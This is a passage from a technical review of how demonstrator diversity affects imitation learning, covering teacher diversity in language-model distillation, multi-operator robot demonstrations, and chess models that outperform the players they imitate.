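A different objection is that the loss does little harm because training mostly removes bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues associate this view with Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025). They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models were more varied when only high-quality outputs were counted. This can happen because a base model that writes one good answer in sixteen has no variety among its good answers, however much its failures differ.

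Karouzos and colleagues tested the objection on six tasks with checkable answers by comparing all answers with the correct ones, as in the first section. For example, if training lowers the embedding distance by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, 60% of the drop remains among correct answers, and they attribute the other 40% to the removal of errors.

The share of the loss that remained was 83% for following instructions, about 60% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval, as reported earlier, and 38% for MBPP, another set of programming problems. So the objection explains most of the loss in programming, a substantial minority of it in mathematics and very little of it in following instructions.

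Correct solutions to GSM8K problems were less varied after fine-tuning. The base model solved a typical problem correctly in about 8.5 of 16 attempts, and those solutions had a Vendi score of 1.7. The fine-tuned models scored 1.3 to 1.6, even though the final Think model had about 15 correct solutions. The Vendi score tends to rise with the number of answers, so this comparison probably understates the narrowing. But the base model's correct solutions were not very varied before fine-tuning either.

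The removal of errors may also explain why the easiest tasks seemed to lose the most variety. After supervised fine-tuning, the Think model kept 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, where it was 92% accurate, and 54% on the MATH geometry problems, where it was 50% accurate. It made many more mistakes on the geometry problems, and those mistakes can add to its variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest another explanation, that easy tasks have a dominant strategy that the model settles on.

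Nobody can split the loss this way for summaries, stories or PRISM, because they have no answer key. Much of the gap between Think and Instruct arose in the summaries. On the two sets of news articles, a language-model judge preferred the base model's summaries to the reference summaries in 26% to 48% of cases, compared with 83% to 95% for the final models. Some of the base model's variety there probably came from poor summaries.

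Where variety among correct answers falls, repeated sampling becomes less useful. Majority voting over 16 answers raised GSM8K accuracy by 24 points for the base model but only 0.4 points for the Think model, which was already at 93% and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that both scored about 49% on algebra problems from MATH. Voting added 7 points for the Think model with its reasoning switched off and 15 points for an RL-Zero model whose correct answers were twice as varied.

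The broader sources may have helped with repeated sampling on HumanEval. The final Instruct model solved fewer problems than Think on one attempt (81.2% against 87.7%) but more within sixteen (98.2% against 95.7%), as one would expect if it had kept more strategies. However, the difference at sixteen attempts is four problems out of 164, and the embedding distances were lower for Instruct's programs than for Think's.

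### Eleven teachers and the same amount of data

A cleaner test varies the number of teachers but keeps the problems, the student and the amount of data the same. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, ran an experiment that allows this, although they measured accuracy, not variety. Eleven teachers each solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems three times. The researchers then fine-tuned five base models on each teacher's solutions separately and tested them on four sets of competition problems.

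They also built mixed datasets with 5,000 solutions. For each problem, they chose one of the 33 available solutions, either at random or using a measure of how well each one suited the student. The table shows the average accuracy after training.

| Student | Best single teacher | Average of single teachers | Random mix | Selected mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 77.4 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 78.6 |
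| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 23.0 | 22.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52.0 | 46.6 | 45.7 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 61.9 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 34.2 | 28.8 | 27.9 | 34.8 |

For every student, the random mix of eleven teachers did slightly worse than the average single teacher and much worse than the best one, so adding teachers did not improve accuracy by itself. One reason is that a larger pool includes worse teachers. Qwen-3-14B scored 54.1 after learning from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, more than 20 points below its score with QwQ-32B.

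The selected mix did much better. To choose solutions, Yang and colleagues measured each token's surprisal and rank before training the student. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the student assigns to the token, and rank is the token's position when all possible tokens are sorted by probability. For each solution, they divided the sum of the ranks, with each rank capped at 100, by the sum of the surprisals. They picked the solution with the lowest ratio.

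A token with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Its ratio of rank to surprisal is 0.65 if it is the student's third choice and 13 if it is the sixtieth. The measure favours low ratios, so it favours text that the student would seldom write but already ranks near the top. It might also favour strategies that the base model knows and rarely uses, though the experiment didn't cover strategies.

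Selection made the pool narrow again, with QwQ-32B supplying between 45% and 77% of the selected solutions, depending on the student. Training on one full set from every teacher, a total of 55,000 solutions, gave higher accuracy than selection for three students and lower accuracy for two. The two approaches differ in the amount of data as well as the mix, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number of teachers.

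### The best teacher depends on the student

The same experiment shows why it is hard to choose a teacher in advance. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 91.1 on the tests, and the much smaller Qwen-3-8B scored 82.5. But Qwen-2.5-7B reached 52.0 after learning from Qwen-3-8B and only 47.3 after learning from DeepSeek-R1. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1 was the better teacher. Across the five students, the average rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its student's was only 0.23, where 1 would mean that better teachers always produced better students. The correlation between a teacher's size and its student's accuracy was practically zero.

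*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples per run. The student's average accuracy on mathematics, programming and science was 44.2 when QwQ-32B answered the mathematics training questions and 41.6 when DeepSeek-R1 did. For programming training questions, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3. Yet DeepSeek-R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B on several of the tests, by 23 points on one set of science and mathematics questions.

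OpenThinker3-7B reached high accuracy with a single teacher, QwQ-32B. It was trained on 1.2 million examples and scored 53% on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. This was about 15 points better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

These results give developers a practical reason to use a narrow pool. They can try several teachers, compare the students' accuracy and keep the teacher whose student scores highest. But this comparison wouldn't show whether that student had lost a valid strategy, because accuracy on one attempt barely falls when that happens.

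### When a mix of teachers helped

Different teachers can still be useful if the method combines their strengths. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (Yun, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared a pool of similar teachers, all QwQ-32B sampled at three slightly different temperatures, with a pool of different ones: QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Both pools solved the same 817 mathematics problems.

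The researchers built the demonstrations in two main ways. In curation, each teacher wrote complete solutions, a separate model scored them by how strongly they pointed to the known answer, and the highest-scoring one became the demonstration. In the researchers' own method, CoRD, the teachers wrote solutions together. Every teacher proposed a next step, the scoring model compared the proposals, and the four most promising partial solutions advanced to the next round.

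The table shows how the students' accuracy on one attempt changed, in percentage points, when different teachers replaced similar ones.

| Student size | Curation, AIME 2024 | Curation, AIME 2025 | CoRD, AIME 2024 | CoRD, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | +0.8 | +1.9 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| 14 billion | −4.4 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| 32 billion | +0.8 | −0.6 | +3.8 | +5.8 |

Using different teachers helped in all six comparisons with CoRD, but had little effect on average with curation. The teachers seem to have been good at different parts of a solution, since the scoring model selected QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B most often for early steps and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus increasingly often towards the end.

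This is a benefit of combining skills, which is different from preserving strategies. Yun and colleagues define their dataset as having one finished solution per problem, so the student doesn't see two valid strategies for the same problem. Dissimilar teachers also reached the right answer more often (in 93.1% of demonstrations, compared with 90.0% for similar teachers), which could explain some or all of the gain. The study did not measure how varied the students' answers were.

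In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) varied who wrote the solutions in a different kind of training, where the model read a solution to a problem and learned to critique it. All the training data concerned one problem, about the wind pressure on a sail. In the main experiment, ten models each wrote ten solutions, and seven teacher models wrote the critiques.

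After this training, with solutions written by ten models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.2% on six mathematics benchmarks. When one model wrote all 100 solutions, the average was 38.7% or 37.6%, depending on the model. Nearly half of the ten-model mix's 3.5-point lead over the better single model came from one benchmark, Minerva. Changing the training problem shifted the average by as much as 5.9 points, so a 3.5-point lead from one problem is only moderate evidence that the mix is better.

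The model learned to imitate the critiques, while the ten writers' solutions were part of the prompt. The experiment suggests that a model can benefit from studying attempts by many people or models, including bad ones, but it doesn't test what happens when more demonstrators write the text the model learns to produce. It also measured only accuracy.

### When teachers average each other out

Even teachers with complementary skills may not pass them on. *Beyond the Best Teacher* (Lu, Chen and Tang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to turn four copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, into specialists. The first copy was trained on all the training problems, and each later copy on those that no earlier copy could solve more than half the time. With eight attempts each, the specialists between them solved an average of 59.3% of the problems across three groups of competitions, compared with 52.7%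 for four models trained on random quarters of the training problems.

A student then generated its own solutions while the specialists assigned a probability to each token. When all four specialists had equal weight, the student averaged 15.8% on seven competition benchmarks, less than the best specialist's 16.4%. Giving more weight to specialists that were reliable on a particular problem raised the student's average to 16.0%. It passed the best specialist's average, reaching 16.7%, only after Lu and colleagues added a term that preserved choices unique to the best specialist for each problem.

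The training loss helps explain why averaging can hide a specialist's strategy. Ordinary fine-tuning heavily penalises a student for dropping a strategy that appears in the data. The basic loss here instead penalises the student for behaviour to which the teachers assign low probability. It approximates the average of KL(π ‖ p) over the teachers, where π is the student's distribution and p is a teacher's. For a fixed set of strategies, it is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities.

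Suppose three teachers solve the circle problem by geometry 99% of the time and by the discriminant 1% of the time, while a fourth uses the discriminant 90% of the time. If all four contributed equally many demonstrations, 23% would use the discriminant, and ordinary fine-tuning would train the student toward that share. The normalized geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities gives the discriminant only 5%, because three of them rarely use it. The effect of a diverse pool therefore depends on both its members and the training method.

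The full method improved accuracy more clearly than coverage. On programming problems, the student solved 20.8% on an average attempt, compared with 19.2% for the best specialist. But within eight attempts it solved 32.9%, slightly below one specialist's 34.3%. Neither figure measures how many strategies the student used.

All the teachers in these experiments were models, so it is unclear how the results apply to people. Two models may have learned from much of the same text, or from each other's outputs, so adding a model could bring less variety than adding a person with a different education. But detailed guidelines can make fifty people write alike. A direct test would hold the prompts, guidelines and number of demonstrations fixed, vary the number of writers, and count the strategies in the trained model's correct answers.

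## Robot learning: when several demonstrators help and when they hurt

Robotics comes closer to such a test because researchers often record which operator gave each demonstration. However, the average of two good robot actions can be a bad one, a problem that language models mostly avoid.

### Why the average action hits the obstacle

Suppose a small robot has to pass an obstacle 40 cm wide. Half of the demonstrators pass 30 cm to the left of its centre and the other half 30 cm to the right. Let a be the robot's sideways position as it passes, in centimetres, with left as negative. A simple form of behaviour cloning trains a network to output one action for each observation and minimises the squared difference between that action and the demonstrator's. The average loss is then

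½(a + 30)² + ½(a − 30)² = a² + 900

With an even split, the loss is lowest at a = 0, so the robot drives into the middle of the obstacle, although every demonstrator avoided it. An uneven split may not prevent the collision. If a share p of the demonstrators passes on the left, the loss is lowest at a = 30(1 − 2p), and the robot clears the obstacle on the right only if p is below one sixth.

The imitation loss −log π(a | s) equals squared error, up to constants, when π is a bell curve of fixed width. A bell curve has one peak, so this policy cannot represent two routes, even if the data contain both. A language model gives every token its own probability, so it can split probability between "left" and "right" without giving any to the options in between.

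Robotics researchers have designed policies that can do the same. The simplest adds several bell curves together, and could put one at −30 and another at 30 here. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes some alternatives. Implicit behavioural cloning learns to assign low "energy" to actions like the demonstrators', and searches for a low-energy action while the robot is running. Behavior Transformer divides the possible actions into discrete groups. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a sequence of actions remains, so different starting noise can lead to different routes.

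These policies can still lose a route. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, trace one cause to smoothness. The policy turns random numbers into actions, and a smooth network cannot jump between distant actions. Suppose the policy draws z from a standard normal distribution, and the action changes by at most 100 cm when z changes by 1. The actions that hit the 40 cm obstacle then fill an interval of z at least 0.4 wide. If that interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2, the two routes are equally likely, but about 16% of draws end in a collision. If it runs from 2 to 2.4, collisions fall to about 1.5%, but the policy takes one of the routes less than 1% of the time.

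*IMLE Policy* (2025) reports both kinds of failure. Flow matching, a method related to diffusion, averaged the demonstrated paths, while Diffusion Policy favoured one of them in some positions. Many benchmarks would not reveal these failures. Datres and colleagues found that standard simulated tasks seldom offer a real choice of action for the same observation, and that networks that output a single action remain competitive on them.

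### One skilled operator against six of mixed skill

The best-known comparison of operators is robomimic, a set of tasks and demonstrations from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). It includes 200 demonstrations of each task from one experienced operator. For most tasks it also includes 300 from a group of six, 50 from each person. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

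The table gives success rates in simulation for a plain policy, which acts on the current observation, and for a policy with memory of earlier observations. In the Can task, the robot moves a drink can between bins. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them.

| Task | Plain, one operator | Plain, six operators | Memory, one operator | Memory, six operators |
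|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Square | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Transport | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

The group gave 50% more demonstrations than the single operator, but its data never led to a higher success rate. Mandlekar and colleagues think this is probably because the data were both "suboptimal and multimodal", meaning that the operators made mistakes and worked in different ways. The comparison cannot separate these causes, because the group's demonstrations were both more varied and less skilled. Each group member also gave only a quarter as many demonstrations as the single operator, so the policy had fewer examples of each person's way of working.

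On the Square task, the same additional demonstrations helped one policy and hurt another. With 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, the policy with memory succeeded 66.0% of the time. Adding 100 from the two worst operators raised this to 73.3%, and adding 100 from the two adequate operators raised it to 74.0%. The plain policy started at 58.7%, and the same additions lowered its success rate to 46.7% and 56.7%, respectively. Memory may help because the robot's recent movements reveal which operator's approach it has begun. Another possible reason is that people act on more than what is in front of them, and a policy needs memory to copy that.

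Policies also did better when they could represent several possible actions. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the mixture of bell curves with a single predicted action, success on the six operators' data fell substantially, with a 58% relative drop on Transport.

Even the policy with memory did better with 200 demonstrations from the one experienced operator (84.0%) than with 200 from any four members of the group. The data don't include a set of 200 demonstrations from several people who are all as skilled as that operator.

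### Adding a second operator

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, started with one skilled operator's demonstrations and added some from someone else. They added 50 demonstrations to the original 50 for the square nut, 10 to the original 30 for a round nut, and 5 to the original 25 for putting a hammer in a drawer. The exception was operator 1 in the two nut tasks, who was the original operator.

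| Training data | Square nut | Round nut | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 38.7% | 13.3% | 24.7% |
| Plus operator 1 | 54.3% | 26.7% | 38.0% |
| Plus operator 2 | 40.3% | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| Plus operator 3 | 37.3% | 17.3% | 8.0% |
| Plus operator 4 | 27.3% | 7.3% | 4.0% |

Adding five demonstrations from another person cut success on the hammer task from 24.7% to 4.0%. Differences in skill probably explain part of the pattern, but results from the square nut task hint that style matters separately. Operator 2 was one of the two experienced people in the robomimic group, yet fifty demonstrations from operator 2 added only 1.6 points, compared with 15.6 for fifty more from the original operator. Two people in the same category can still differ in skill, so this result doesn't establish that style has a separate effect.

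The policies in the table minimise squared error, so they are the kind that steers into the obstacle. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a mixture of two bell curves, one for each operator. It generally did worse, and much the same operators helped or hurt. Results differed in several cases for a policy with memory. On the hammer task, operator 3's demonstrations raised its success rate from 43.3% to 48.0%. Demonstrations from operators 1 and 2, which had helped the policies in the table, lowered it to 30.0% and 24.7%. Whether a demonstrator is compatible therefore depends partly on the model that learns from them.

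To predict which demonstrations would hurt, Gandhi and colleagues scored every step of a new one. They trained five networks on the original data and measured how much the networks' predictions differed. If the difference is below a threshold η, the situation counts as familiar and the score is

M = 1 − min((π(s) − a)²/λ, 1)

Here π(s) is the action the original policy predicts, a is the new operator's action, and λ sets how large a difference is acceptable. In unfamiliar situations the score is always 1. If the original operator always passed the obstacle at −30 cm, a new operator who passes at 30 cm differs by 60 cm, and the score is zero for any λ up to 3,600. The score does not depend on whether the robot got past the obstacle.

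Removing low-scoring steps raised success with operator 4's square-nut data from 27.3% to 37.3%, which is still no better than leaving that operator out. It also raised success with the original operator's extra demonstrations from 54.3% to 61.0%, so the filter probably removes clumsy steps as well as alternative styles.

Gandhi and colleagues then used the score to coach new operators. The operators first watched five of the original operator's demonstrations. While giving their own, they saw a red signal whenever an action scored as incompatible, and they had to redo demonstrations with too many such actions. In one test, a real robot arm holding a pan had to slide a fried egg onto a plate. The original operator always tilted the pan forward, and the resulting policy succeeded 60% of the time. After four users each added five demonstrations in their own style, the average success rate fell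 to 30%. With five coached demonstrations from each user instead, it rose to 85%. One user had tilted the pan sideways, which works for a person, but the policy that learned from both styles moved sideways and forward and then failed.

The users gave their coached demonstrations second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. That explanation does not apply to the round-nut task, where the researchers randomly assigned 16 people to coaching or no coaching. Average success was 15.7% with coaching and 9.6% without.

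Coaching works by removing variety from the pool, and Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem. In their example, if the first operator pours the cereal before the milk, the system will steer later operators towards "cereal-first", whatever they prefer. Their tests also don't show how useful the removed styles might have been, because they didn't block the original approach to see whether the robot could use another.

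### Differences in path and differences in speed

Some differences between operators are not differences in strategy. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish the path a robot takes from its speed. In Push-T, a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, it can approach the block from the left or the right. Shi and colleagues consider this variety meaningful and want to keep it, but they regard differences in speed along the same path as noise.

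Differences in speed between operators cause problems because many robot policies predict a fixed number of future steps at once. Suppose the policy predicts 32 steps, and one operator moves 2 mm per step while another moves 4 mm. From the same starting point, the first operator's data show a movement of 64 mm and the second's show 128 mm. The policy has to treat these as different actions, although both operators are doing the same thing.

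Shi and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the typical speed from the camera images. For each training example, they chose the stretch of the demonstration whose total movement best matched that speed and resampled it to the standard number of steps. In the example, the typical movement is 96 mm, so they would take 48 steps from the slow operator and 24 from the fast one. Both stretches cover the same distance and keep their original paths. The speed network averages its data, as the obstacle-hitting policy does, but this does little harm because a speed halfway between two workable speeds usually works too.

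The method was tested with GO-1, a robot model, on four real-world tasks: pouring water, folding shorts, making a sandwich and wiping a table. GO-1 was pretrained on a tenth of AgiBot World, a collection of over a million demonstrations, and then fine-tuned on each task. A score of 1 means the robot completed every part of a task.

| Where speeds were evened out | Pour water | Fold shorts | Sandwich | Wipe table | Average |
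|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Pretraining only | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The increase from 0.46 to 0.53 is a 15% gain, about as much as the model gained from 2.5 times as much pretraining data. In a separate test with the fully pretrained model, 60 demonstrations with even speeds gave better results than 120 with uneven speeds on both sandwich-making and table-wiping. With only 15 demonstrations, even speeds raised the sandwich score from 0.35 to 0.52.

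This is good evidence that differences in speed can confuse a policy. The case for keeping different paths rests more on reasoning, since the experiments did not test removing that variety or count the paths the trained model used. They also did not vary the number of operators, and some of the variation in speed comes from individuals who are inconsistent between attempts. Shi and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for tasks like table tennis, where the right speed depends on the ball.

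### How much variety a policy can use

Even variety in paths can be excessive. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measured it and compared it with success. They took the parts of each demonstration where the arm moves freely towards or away from an object, and marked 50 equally spaced points along the path, which removes differences in speed. They then shifted, rotated and scaled the paths so that only their shapes differed. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the independent directions in which the shapes vary, and p_j is the share of the total in direction j, the measure is

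H = −Σ p_j ln p_j + ln Σ λ_j

The first term increases with the number of independent ways the shapes vary, and the second increases with the size of the variation. The measure does not count strategies. For example, demonstrations that pass an obstacle on the left or the right use two strategies but vary in a single direction. A pool that spreads smoothly over a range of paths can get the same score as one that splits into two groups.

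Luo and colleagues used a planning program to produce demonstrations in simulation, which let them control the variety. The program sent the arm through a point on a circle above the target. Enlarging the circle raised H from 2.90 to 3.67 when the program chose the point at random, but H was only 3.00 even with the largest circle when the arm always approached from the same direction. They trained Diffusion Policy from scratch on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks, stacking cubes and inserting a peg.

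The robot succeeded most often when the demonstrations were moderately varied. When they varied too little, they covered too narrow a range of movements for the robot to recover from small deviations. With too much variety, the robot sometimes chose the wrong approach or blended two incompatible ones, which was most harmful close to contact with the object.

The best amount of variety was lower when there were more demonstrations, since these already covered more situations. It also depended on the task and the model. On the easier peg task, success soon levelled off and then dropped more sharply as variety increased. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a model with extensive pretraining, on cube stacking, more variety lowered success throughout the range they tested. This case is the closest to fine-tuning a language model, because the model has already learned a wide range of behaviour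 before fine-tuning.

Results on a real robot arm were similar. Three people collected 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety. Success at cube stacking peaked at an H of about 3.3, while placing a toy panda in a basket and opening a drawer worked best with the least varied demonstrations. Luo and colleagues suggest first checking how well a model does with uniform demonstrations, because a model that already succeeds has less to gain from variety.

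These results favour consistent demonstrations when the aim is to succeed on one attempt at a familiar task. They don't measure how many approaches the policy kept, or whether it could switch to another when one became impossible. On the real robot, the same three people gave the demonstrations at every level of variety, so the experiment varied how they moved but kept the number of demonstrators fixed.

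### One action per observation

For developers who do want several strategies, a varied demonstrator may not be enough. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, found that the way researchers record the data can prevent a robot from learning the variety. A standard robot dataset pairs each observation with the action the demonstrator took. The robot almost never returns to exactly the same position and camera image, so the data contain one action per observation. The data are therefore equally consistent with a demonstrator who chooses at random and with one who always reacts the same way to the same scene but is sensitive to tiny differences in it.

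Chew Chia and colleagues built an artificial task to isolate the effect. Each observation has 16 numbers, and only one of them, z, matters. An action also has 16 numbers and is valid if the first falls in any of four separate intervals, whose positions depend on z. The demonstrator uses all four intervals equally often.

They then kept the total at 1,000 recorded actions and varied how many belonged to each observation. The three datasets had 1 action for each of 1,000 observations, 10 actions for each of 100, and 100 actions for each of 10. They trained a diffusion policy on each dataset and sampled 1,000 actions from it at every observation they tested.

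With one recorded action, the policy's valid samples at a training observation all fell into one interval, even though the demonstrator used four. With 100 recorded actions, the policy spread its samples evenly over all four. Ten recorded actions brought most of the benefit, as expected, since ten random choices among the four intervals include any given one with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or 0.94. With only one recorded action, drawing 100 samples from the policy instead of 10 barely increased the share of the demonstrator's behaviour that the policy covered.

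The policies had largely memorised their training actions. In theory, a diffusion policy with enough capacity and training reproduces exactly the actions stored at each observation. Chew Chia and colleagues use this to split the policy's error into two parts:

distance(policy, demonstrator) ≤ distance(policy, data) + distance(data, demonstrator)

The distance is how far, on average, actions would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The first part was small for all three policies, so nearly all the error came from how poorly the recorded actions represented the demonstrator.

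In the obstacle example, that part shrinks as more actions are recorded at the same position. If the demonstrator passes on each side half the time, a single recorded action puts all the probability on one side. Half of it would have to move 60 cm to match the demonstrator, which gives an average distance of 30 cm. The expected distance falls to about 7.4 cm with ten recorded actions and 2.4 cm with a hundred. If single actions are recorded at more positions instead, the average stays at 30 cm.

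A policy can avoid this limit by learning from neighbouring observations instead of memorising each one. The policy with one action per observation did so when Chew Chia and colleagues increased the total to 100,000 recorded actions. It stopped reproducing its training examples and matched the demonstrator about as well as the other two. The advantage of repeated recording is therefore limited to sparse data, at least for this task and network. The advantage also shrank as new observations became less like those in the training data.

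A varied pool of demonstrators can still produce a policy with only one strategy for each situation. Suppose fifty operators each drive past an obstacle once, from slightly different starting points, and half of them go left. The data then contain both routes, but only one for each starting point. A policy that memorises these demonstrations will go left from some positions and right from others, but will always take the same route from any one position. Hiring fifty more operators would help if it made the data dense enough for the policy to generalise, but asking a few operators to repeat the same situation could be a cheaper way to record both routes from the same starting point.

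### Unloading a truck

Chew Chia and colleagues then applied repeated recording to a more realistic task. A simulated two-dimensional robot had 80 seconds to move four boxes from a truck to a conveyor belt with a suction gripper. The demonstrator was a planning program that checked the possible grasps in random order, so it might choose a different box, or a different side of the same box, if run twice. The planner succeeded in 95.8% of test episodes.

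The standard dataset contained every step of the program's runs. For the other, the researchers picked a random tenth of the steps and had the program generate ten separate plans from each. Both datasets covered the same 2,000 box arrangements, and each held 370,000 training examples. In one example with four possible grasps, ten samples from the policy trained on repeated plans included three of the grasps, while all ten from the standard policy used the same one.

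This variety made search more useful. Before each move, the robot could sample several plans, simulate the start of each and carry out the most promising one. The policy with repeated recording did much better with ten plans than the standard policy did with a hundred. It also succeeded more often without any search, so in this case keeping the alternatives did not reduce accuracy on a single attempt.

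The researchers also used the search to produce better demonstrations, trained each policy on its own results, and repeated the process. The policy with repeated recording became faster at unloading, although its success rate fell slightly in later rounds. The standard policy succeeded more often over time but hardly got faster, probably because its plans were too similar for the search to find a better one.

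Adding randomness to the standard policy was a poor substitute for repeated recording, because random variation around one grasp does not teach the policy about the others. Noise in its processing of the camera image brought its success rate with search close to that of repeated recording, but it unloaded more slowly, and without search it failed more often than before. Noise in the training actions helped only slightly. Stopping training early kept the policy's choices more varied and improved search, but those choices were less like the demonstrator's.

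Repeated recording took about 30 times as much computation for the same number of examples, because each extra plan yielded only one example, while an ordinary run yields one at every step. Human operators would have to return to the same situation and act again, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with real boxes. The test is strong evidence about what recording can lose, but because its only demonstrator was a single program, it doesn't show how much a given number of human operators would add.

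### Weighting demonstrators by skill

If a pool mixes good and bad operators, a natural remedy is to estimate each one's skill and rely more on the best. But these estimates may underrate the skill of operators who use unusual but valid strategies.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, propose a recent method of this kind, LEOS-IL. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, one optimal and one worse. If demonstrator i follows the optimal policy with probability α_i, the distribution of that person's observations and actions is

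ρ_i = α_i ρ_optimal + (1 − α_i) ρ_worse

The method is not given the values of α. It trains a classifier to identify which demonstrator produced each action, and uses the differences between demonstrators to work out which actions belong to the optimal policy. It then updates its estimate of each α and repeats these steps. Finally, it trains a new policy by trial and error in the environment, with a higher reward for actions that look optimal.

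Three drivers might all avoid the obstacle but pass it on the left in 90%, 50% and 10% of their runs. Their data fit the equation perfectly if passing on the left is optimal, passing on the right is worse, and the values of α are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The method could therefore rate the third driver as nearly incompetent. It asks a person to check a few of its labels and reverses them all if most are wrong. But reversing them here would just make passing on the left the error instead, because the model cannot represent both routes as good.

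According to Pan and colleagues, an earlier method, ILEED, treats unskilled behaviour as random choice. This can also go wrong, because the method may discount a skilled demonstrator who uses a less common strategy. Suppose there are only two actions, and four of five drivers always pass on the left while the fifth always passes on the right. If both routes are modelled as optimal, in the proportions 80% and 20%, the average log-probability of the data is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. If only the left is modelled as optimal and the fifth driver as choosing at random, the average is 0.2 ln 0.5, or −0.14. The second explanation fits better, so the method would discount the fifth driver, who never made a mistake. This case is simplified, and random choice would explain such consistent behaviour less well if there were many more possible actions.

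Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated walking and swimming tasks, using six artificial demonstrators that each mixed a good policy with a poor one. In the main test, the good policy's share ranged from 10% to 90%. On Ant, which simulates a four-legged robot, the good policy scored about 6,770 and the poor one 1,270. LEOS-IL scored 6,085, compared with 1,342 for ordinary behaviour cloning, and it estimated the demonstrators' skill almost exactly. Part of its lead comes from practice in the environment, which behaviour cloning does not include.

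The method can evidently separate good behaviour from bad when there is only one good policy. All the tests were of this kind, so they could not show whether the method would reject a second good policy. That risk is greatest when all the demonstrators are competent, because they then differ mostly in strategy.

Judging demonstrations by their results would avoid the problem in simple cases, since both routes past the obstacle end with the robot safely on the other side. For tasks without such a clear test, Pan and colleagues mention a method called L2D, which uses a few quality labels to recognise good demonstrations across different styles. Its success then depends heavily on who gives the labels, because someone who has always passed on the left may mark down a clean pass on the right.

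## Chess: what a model gains from imitating many players

In the robot experiments, combining demonstrations from people who worked differently often made the trained model worse. In chess, a model can benefit from differences between players because their mistakes partly cancel out. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that this can make a model better than every player it imitates, and they trained models that achieved this. But the step that removes the players' mistakes also removes good moves that only a minority of them play.

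Earlier signs of the effect came from Maia, a family of chess models trained to predict human moves, with nine versions for different skill levels. Maia 1 learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* notes that each version plays above the level of the players it learned from, because it is meant to play their average move. Zhang and Malach (2024) name this as the main inspiration for their work in a blog post, *Transcendence*.

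### Why copying the mixture is not enough

Suppose k players are equally likely to supply the move in any position, and f_i(y | x) is the probability that player i plays move y in position x. Ideal imitation learns the pool's average, as derived earlier, which here is

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x)

A reward measures how good each move is, for example by the chance of winning after it. Let R(f) be the average reward when f chooses the moves. Zhang and colleagues say that a trained model f̂ achieves "transcendence" if

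R(f̂) > max R(f_i)

where the maximum is over the players. The model must therefore beat the best player in the pool, not just the average one.

A model that samples from the plain mixture can't outperform the best player it imitates. Sampling this way is equivalent to picking one of the k players at random for each move and copying what that player would do, so the model's average reward is (1/k) Σ R(f_i), which can't exceed the largest R(f_i).

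Lowering the temperature toward zero changes the result, because the model then plays the move with the highest probability in the mixture, which amounts to a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that if choosing moves by this vote beats the best player, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

### Two votes

Choosing moves by vote helps only when the players' mistakes are scattered. For example, three players might each find the best move in a position 40% of the time. When they miss it, the first always plays mistake A, the second B and the third C. An equal mixture of the three gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.2. A vote picks the most probable move, so it always finds the best one, although each player misses it more often than not. If all three made mistake A instead, A would have a probability of 0.6 and the vote would always choose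 it.

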